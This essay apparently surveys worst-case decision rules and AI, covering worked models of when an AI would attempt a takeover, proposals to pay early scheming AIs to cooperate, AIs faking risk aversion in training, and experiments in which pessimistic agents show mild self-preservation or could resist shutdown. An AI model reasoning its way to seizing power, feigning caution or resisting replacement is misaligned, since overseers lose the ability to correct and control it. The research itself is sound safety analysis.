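Suppose humanity and an AI have resources worth 1 to divide this year and the same again next year. A war in either year would destroy a fifth of the resources not yet divided and give the winner the rest. Humanity has a 70 percent chance of winning now but would have only 10 percent next year, so war is worth 1.12 to it now and would be worth 0.08 next year. The AI offers humanity 0.6 in each year. Both sides would prefer this to war, but next year the AI will be strong enough to break the agreement.

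If humanity maximizes expected value and thinks the AI is 90 percent likely to keep the deal, it values the deal at about 1.15 and accepts. If it uses maximin and can't rule out betrayal, it values the deal at 0.6 this year and 0.08 next year, or 0.68 in total. War is worth more than that, so it attacks. But if it also can't rule out that its chance of winning now is only 40 percent, it values war at 0.64 and accepts the deal. Goldstein's suggestions include measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth, which would reduce the reason to strike first.

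### When an attempt to take power is attractive

The theorems of Turner and colleagues suggest that power is useful for many goals, but an AI also has to consider what it would risk by seeking it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out three kinds of conditions for an AI to seek power in ways its developers don't intend. It must act on plans, and the plans it considers must include seeking power in these ways. It must care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. And it must judge the attempt better overall than its best alternative.

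Carlsmith thinks people have paid too little attention to the last condition. Besides the chance of success, he lists four things that affect it:

- satisfaction, or how good the best alternative is for the AI
- ambition, or how much it values the power it would gain
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there
- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes trying and failing

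Writing $N$, $A$, $I$ and $F$ for these and $p$ for the chance of success, the attempt is attractive, roughly, when

$$p\,(A - I) - (1-p)\,F \;>\; N.$$

His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose the money is worth 10 to her, lying and stealing count as a loss of 3, getting caught is a total loss of 8, and her ordinary job is worth 2. Stealing is then better than keeping her job only if her chance of success is above two thirds. If her best guess is 80 percent but she can't rule out 50 percent, she steals if she maximizes expected value but stays honest if she follows maximin.

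But her restraint depends on trusting her employer. If she also can't rule out that the company is about to frame her for theft, and that being framed would be as bad for her as getting caught, then her worst case is −8 if she stays honest and −0.5 if she steals, so she steals.

An AI that expects its developers to replace it is in a similar position. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening such an AI with punishment would achieve little, since it already expects to be turned off even if it behaves. In Carlsmith's terms, resisting and failing is hardly worse for the AI than cooperating. A developer can change this by making cooperation more rewarding, which doesn't require the AI to share the developer's goals.

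Carlsmith notes that the classic arguments about AI takeover leave out most of this calculation. They concern a system so powerful that it would almost certainly succeed, and by so many routes that it could avoid any it found objectionable. Failure aversion and inhibition then hardly matter, and even a mild preference for power is enough to motivate a takeover. For weaker systems, he thinks developers should work on both what an AI wants and what its options are. Societies do the same with crime when they teach children that it is wrong and also try to make it difficult.

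### Offering a deal

Suppose an AI can either attempt to take power, with a 30 percent chance of gaining 100 and otherwise nothing, or accept a deal that gives it 20. If it is risk-neutral, it makes the attempt, because the expected gain is 30. If its utility is the square root of what it receives, it takes the deal, because the attempt has an expected utility of 3 and the deal has a utility of about 4.5.

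A risk-neutral maximin AI that knew the 30 percent figure to be correct would gamble too, since it would have only one model to consider. But if the figure is only its best guess, and it can't rule out that the attempt is certain to fail, the attempt has a worst case of 0. The AI then takes the deal if it is sure that its developers will honour it. If they might break the deal and give it nothing, both options have a worst case of 0, and maximin gives it no reason to prefer either.

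The next table shows how likely payment has to be before each AI prefers the deal. For the maximin AIs, that likelihood is the lowest chance of payment they can't rule out.

| AI | Offer of 20 | Offer of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Never accepts | Above 75 percent |
| Square-root utility | Above 67 percent | Above 47 percent |
| Maximin, success at least 10 percent likely | Above 50 percent | Above 25 percent |
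| Maximin, success may be impossible | Above 0 | Above 0 |

Doubling the offer makes the first three AIs easier to satisfy but makes no difference to the last one.

### Paying early systems to cooperate

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes deals with AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to have even a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such a system has poor alternatives because more capable successors will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals. Developers could pay it to reveal that its goals differ from theirs, to stop undermining safety research and to help make later systems safe.

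Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests putting the money in a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would then have a stake in a future that humans control, and it would have to trust the trustees more than the company that built it.

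Negotiating is risky for the AI. If it admits to having other goals, the developers might use the admission against it and give it nothing in return. A maximin AI that can't rule this out may prefer to say nothing, even when an AI that maximizes expected value would negotiate. Redwood Research recommends promising compensation for disclosure, but that promise also has to be credible.

These deals could work even with some risk-neutral AIs, provided their chances of taking power are very small. Forethought proposes training more capable AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would accept smaller offers. A risk-neutral AI with an even chance of taking over the universe would want more than half of it in return for cooperating. Ordinary risk aversion may not be enough, because the offer an AI requires can still grow with the total it could seize. The AI with square-root utility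 and a 30 percent chance of success, for example, wants at least 9 percent of that total.

Forethought therefore recommends the utility function described earlier, which levels off as wealth grows. The one-off payment of about $394 in that example equals roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10 percent a year. An AI ten thousand times less risk-averse would need about $1,000 a day. It would be nearly risk-neutral about small bets, seeing little difference between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, but Forethought thinks its work could easily be worth $1,000 a day.

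The same attitude makes the AI hard to bribe. If it thinks its developers are 51 percent likely to pay it $394, an outsider it considers only 50 percent likely to pay can't win it over, even by offering the universe. This utility function also gives the AI the same attitude to a bet however rich it becomes, whereas Kasa and Lei's investors took more risk as they became wealthier.

### Doubts about these proposals

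Forethought would train AIs on small gambles, some with real money, and reward the choices that a suitably risk-averse agent would make. Nobody can safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world during training, so its caution has to carry over from small stakes to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this on hypothetical choices with a small language model, Qwen3-8B. Forethought reports that the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly. An AI that already had ambitious goals might also fake caution during training, though Forethought hopes risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before that becomes a problem.

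Some critics expect a cautious AI to accept payment for years, then take over once it is strong enough to do so safely. An AI with Forethought's utility function that was certain of receiving $800 would rebel only if it thought success more than 99.97 percent likely. If it thought payment only 90 percent likely, that threshold would drop to a little under 90 percent. A very powerful system might well be that confident of success, which is why Forethought wants to make its deals with earlier systems.

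The critics add that a less cautious AI might attempt a takeover too early and fail, which would give people a clear warning. That is an advantage, but it requires tolerating attempts that might succeed. A risk-averse AI could provide a warning more safely by spending its pay on what it actually wants, although people might find that evidence less convincing than a failed takeover.

Risk aversion can also make an AI less obedient. Forethought accepts that an AI that cares strongly about avoiding catastrophe may refuse an instruction that slightly raises the chance of one. Paying the AI reduces the problem, because it can use the money to soften the harm. If it is 90 percent sure it would receive and spend its pay even in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that raise the risk up to about tenfold. But if the original risk is tiny, some useful instructions might raise it a thousandfold.

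These deals all depend on the AI believing it will be paid. It has reason to doubt this, because developers control almost everything an AI reads and some already train AIs on invented facts. Forethought and Redwood Research both recommend building a record of kept promises. Each honoured deal makes the next payment seem more likely to an expected-value AI. But the record helps with a maximin AI only if it rules out models in which the developer breaks its promise, or raises the lowest chance of payment among the models the AI considers.

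Suppose an AI gives a 90 percent probability to its developers honouring all their deals and 10 percent to their honouring only half. If it drops improbable models as Cohen and Hutter's learner does, with a threshold of 99.9 percent, it will drop the second model after seven honoured deals in a row. But developers who keep every small promise so that they can break a large one would produce the same record, so no number of small payments would make the AI drop a model in which they plan to do this. Forethought's daily wage partly avoids the problem, because developers who pay a few cents a day may never have to make a large promise.

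## What worst-case agents have done in experiments

Most of the agents described so far exist only in theorems and worked examples. Researchers have also built and run pessimistic agents, usually in small simulated worlds where an agent controls little beyond its own movements.

### A pessimist beside a cliff

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an early worst-case learner that Heger proposed in 1994. It keeps an estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ of what it will earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it updates that estimate, using the reward $r$ it received, the state $s'$ it reached and a discount factor $\gamma$:

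$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\Big).$$

The estimate can only fall, so it comes to reflect the worst outcome that has ever followed the action. Unlike maximin over models, this rule ignores probabilities entirely, as Harsanyi's traveller did.

Planning for the worst case sometimes lowers the average reward only slightly. In one of Heger's examples, one policy earns 311 on average but may earn only 44, while another always earns 310. The worst-case learner chooses the second, giving up 1 on average to avoid the risk of earning only 44.

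In 2003 Gaskett tested Heger's method in a grid where the agent could go over a cliff by chance. He found the method extremely pessimistic, and Cohen and Hutter summarise his result as showing that such pessimism did more harm than good.

A simple constructed example shows how planning for the worst case can lead to drastic action. Suppose a walker starts at the edge of a cliff, several moves from its goal. Each turn carries a penalty of 1, even if the walker stands still, and a fall adds 100 and ends the walk. On every route, a gust could blow the walker over the edge. In the worst case, it falls after several moves, for a total penalty of more than 101. Jumping immediately gives a penalty of exactly 101. Once Heger's learner has learned about the gusts, it therefore jumps, even if a gust comes only once in a million moves. The worst case includes a fall whether or not it jumps, so it chooses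 the option with fewer moves.

Gaskett also proposed a milder rule, in which the agent assumes that at each future step it will take the worst available action with some probability $\kappa$, and the best one otherwise. Suppose a path along the cliff needs one more careful step, which earns 10, while a step off the edge loses 100. With $\kappa$ at 1 percent, the path is worth 8.9, and with $\kappa$ at 10 percent it is worth −1. If a route away from the edge is worth 8, the agent takes the path when $\kappa$ is 1 percent and the other route when it is 10 percent. Neither version of the agent could make the cliff itself safer, for example by putting up a fence.

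### Training against an opponent

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) turned nature, the imagined opponent in worst-case theory, into a second learner. One neural network moved the joints of a simulated robot and earned reward for a task such as running forward. The other pushed on the robot's body and gained whatever the first one lost. The researchers trained the two networks in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learned.

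The pushes represented errors in the simulator, since unexpected friction, for example, acts like an extra force on the foot. The limit on the opponent's strength therefore determines how pessimistic the training is. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, while setting it too high prevents the robot from achieving anything.

The opponent learned effective tactics. In one task, the robot was a cart balancing a pole. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the opponent pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up to keep the pole from falling, and risked running out of bounds.

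Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers for each task. On the four harder tasks, controllers trained against an opponent scored higher on average than ordinary ones, even when nothing pushed them during the test. They were also more robust to changes in body weight and friction. For a two-legged walker, the best controller trained against an opponent scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best ordinary one. For a one-legged hopper, the best ordinary controller was slightly ahead, at 3,614 to 3,590.

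The gains without an opponent are surprising because robust rules usually do worse when the baseline model is right, as Sargent's interest-rate rule did. No plan can beat the best expected-value plan under that model, so ordinary training must have missed that plan, and practice in difficult situations helped the other controllers get closer to it. Pessimism helped these controllers learn, but this doesn't show that planning for the worst case is a better goal.

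These robots resisted the pushes and kept running, but they controlled only their own joints and had no way to restrain the opponent. Researchers have continued to develop this kind of training, for example in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025).

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. The records cover only some situations, so many algorithms are pessimistic about the rest. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this pessimism can produce good behaviour even when the rewards in the records are wrong.

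The experiments involved about 16,000 agents. Some learned from the true rewards, and others from rewards that were all zero, random, or the true ones with the sign reversed. One task was to make a hopper move forward quickly without falling, for up to 1,000 steps. The table shows results for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, trained on records from a mediocre controller. A score of 100 matches an expert.

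| Controller | Average steps completed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The one that produced the records | 457 | 44.3 |
| Direct imitation of the records | 541 | 53.3 |
| ATAC, true rewards | 840 | 88.1 |
| ATAC, all rewards zero | 1,000 | 94.0 |
| ATAC, random rewards | 999 | 92.3 |
| ATAC, reversed rewards | 998 | 91.5 |

For all four ATAC rows, the researchers had deleted the moments when the hopper fell. A record that would have ended in a fall stopped before it, and the algorithm treated whatever came next as terrible. The hopper had to stay upright to remain within the records for the full 1,000 steps. The hoppers that stayed up longest in these records had also travelled furthest, so an agent that stayed up tended to do the task well.

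Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to never leaving the recorded situations},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward it learns from, right or wrong. The constraint covers the whole future. An imitator, by contrast, copies one familiar action after another and may follow them to a point where the records end.

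The effect depends on the records. With more varied hopper records, ATAC scored 99 with true rewards but only 48 with reversed ones, because the agent could stay within the data in many ways, most of them worse at the task. In another task, every recorded episode lasted 1,000 steps, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitators. The researchers also chose each agent's degree of pessimism by checking its true score, so they used the true reward even when the agent was trained without it.

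Wrong rewards did not cause every failure. CQL, another offline algorithm, scored 81 with the true rewards on one set of records for a two-legged walker, and about 2 when the rewards were all zero. But it also scored about 2 with the true rewards after the researchers deleted the falls from the records.

Pessimism can also make an agent safer even when it isn't penalised for unsafe acts. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 sets of records and trained ATAC on what remained. ATAC stayed within the safety limit in nine cases, compared with seven when the best specialised method was chosen for each case. On two driving tasks, however, ATAC exceeded the limit more than fivefold, so removing unsafe examples didn't reliably prevent unsafe behaviour.

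### Passivity or self-preservation?

A second pessimistic algorithm, PSPI, also learned from the varied hopper records. With reversed rewards, it stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and scored 31, about what a hopper earns by standing still. With true rewards, it scored 99.

The hopper was passive in that it hardly moved, but it also gave up reward to stay upright. The true reward includes a bonus of 1 for every step without a fall, so the reversed reward subtracted 1 for each of those steps. An agent that maximised this reward, and correctly predicted that a fall would end the episode, would have fallen over to stop the losses. PSPI, however, had no records of what followed a fall, and its settings let it treat the unknown as up to twice as bad as receiving the worst reward forever.

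In other tasks, the same motive led agents to act. Li and colleagues trained agents to operate a simulated robot arm for tasks such as opening a door. Failed attempts in the records stopped after 500 steps, while successful ones ended in a state that the algorithm treated as lasting forever. Under the random and reversed rewards, the long failures generally earned more than the successes. On most tasks, ATAC and PSPI still reached the goal about as often as the imitators, or more often, because reaching it let them stay within the recorded data, which they would eventually have left if they had kept delaying.

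This is a mild form of self-preservation, but the agent keeps itself in familiar territory, which may have little to do with its own existence. The researchers deleted the falls partly because, if they had kept them and marked them as endings, lying on the ground would have become another state in which the hopper could stay forever.

Whether a worst-case agent resists shutdown may also depend on its records. If they include shutdowns as ordinary endings to tasks, pessimism about the unknown gives the agent no special reason to resist one. If its developers delete the records of shutdowns, shutdown becomes unfamiliar and the agent may try to avoid it. Li and colleagues never tried to switch off their agents during a task, so their experiments didn't test this.

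Familiar behaviour can also be harmful. Suppose the longest records of a reservoir come from operators who locked everybody else out of the control room. A pessimistic agent trained on those records might do the same, because the operators in them stayed in operation that way. Li and colleagues warn that when training data is skewed towards behaviour the user doesn't want, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

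### Agents that apply the rule directly

Heger's learner planned for the worst outcome, and the offline algorithms avoided anything outside their records. The infra-Bayesian agent built by Aryal and colleagues is closer to maximin because it takes the worst case over a set of models. In the earlier test with two levers, one of which might carry a trap, it had a catastrophe rate of 4 percent in mostly risky worlds, compared with 65 percent for a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected them to be safe.

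But a Bayesian agent that correctly expected danger did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one, so pessimism helped only when the agent's prior was bad.

In another test, one lever gave a reward with a probability between 30 and 70 percent and the other with a probability between 40 and 80 percent. An unknown process could change both probabilities before every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guaranteed it an average reward of at least 0.4 per round. It would have kept doing so even if the first lever had given more reward for a long time, because an adversary could have been luring it. An agent that gave every permitted pair of probabilities equal weight would also have chosen the second lever, so this test doesn't distinguish pessimism from a sensible prior either.

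Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. The agent can also take a second box, which always holds $1. The agent followed the best policy, taking only the closed box when the predictor was right more than 55 percent of the time. It knew exactly how the predictor worked, so it had no ambiguity to be pessimistic about.

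All these tasks are stateless, meaning that nothing the agent does changes the choices it faces later. They can show which lever a pessimist prefers and how quickly it learns to avoid a trap, but not whether it would dismantle the trap, save for a bad year or stop somebody else from using the levers. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step tasks to future work.

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) gave their agents more freedom by leaving them to work out which actions were cautious. Each agent keeps several candidate reward functions for unfamiliar situations and looks for a policy that does well even under the unfavourable functions. The researchers made the cautious action progressively less obvious across a series of tasks. The 2025 journal version concentrates on agents that meet unfamiliar situations after training. If a task included a drastic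 action, such an agent could in principle discover that it was the most cautious one.

### A test that offers control

None of these agents could hoard supplies, pay for information or restrict another agent. The risk-averse language model that Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested made only hypothetical choices. These experiments therefore don't show whether a pessimistic agent would take control if it could.

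Adding a switch to Pinto and colleagues' set-up that disables the robot's opponent, but reduces the robot's reward when pressed, would begin to answer that. A controller trained without an opponent would gain nothing by pressing it. One trained against a strong opponent should press it if the opponent's pushes would lose the robot more reward than pressing the switch, and should stop pressing it if the opponent can make the switch fail. This would show whether adversarial training teaches a robot to disable an opponent as well as to withstand one.

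A fuller test could use the farm on the river, with one program playing the farmer and another the landowner, who earns less if the farmer locks his gate. Waiting, storing water and locking the gate would have the same payoffs as waiting, storing water and building the dam had before. The farmer could also buy a truthful report on the landowner's plans for 0.2 before choosing. The expected-value farmer again puts the chance of diversion at 10 percent. In the last two rows, he takes 1 percentage point from that 10 percent for each new model.

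| What the farmer can't rule out | Expected-value choice | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing bad | Wait | Wait |
| The landowner diverts the river | Buy the report | Lock the gate |
| He diverts it and the lock fails | Buy the report | Store water |
| He diverts it, the lock fails and the store leaks | Buy the report | Wait |

Each row includes the possibilities in the rows above it. If pessimistic agents behaved as the last column predicts, the experiment would confirm that doubts about the landowner lead an agent to seek control, and that doubts about the farmer's own measures lead it back to waiting. The experimenters would need to check which models the agent considers, because a learning agent may not consider the ones they intended. They should also run the game over many seasons and let the landowner retaliate. A single season would not reveal whether an agent stores more every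 year, or locks the gate only when it expects no response.

Language models could play the same game, but hoarding alone wouldn't show that a model follows maximin. A model might also hoard because it assigns a high probability to diversion, places very little value on an ordinary harvest, or copies the many people in its training text who stock up before a storm. Similarly, people in the insurance experiments paid more for protection when the odds were ambiguous, even though they weren't strict pessimists.

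A better test would keep the best guess fixed and change only the ambiguity. Suppose the experimenters put the chance of diversion at 40 percent, with a possible range of 35 to 45 percent, and don't offer the report. Waiting is then worth at least 6.4 and locking the gate is worth 6, so both kinds of agent wait. If the range widens to between 10 and 70 percent, an expected-value agent still waits, because its best guess hasn't changed. A maximin agent locks the gate, because waiting is now worth only 4.4 in the worst case.

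A language model that switched in this way would be averse to ambiguity, but a softer rule than maximin could also make it switch. To tell these rules apart, the experimenters could then say that a chance near 70 percent is very unlikely, though still possible. A model following a softer rule might go back to waiting, while a strict maximin agent would keep the gate locked.
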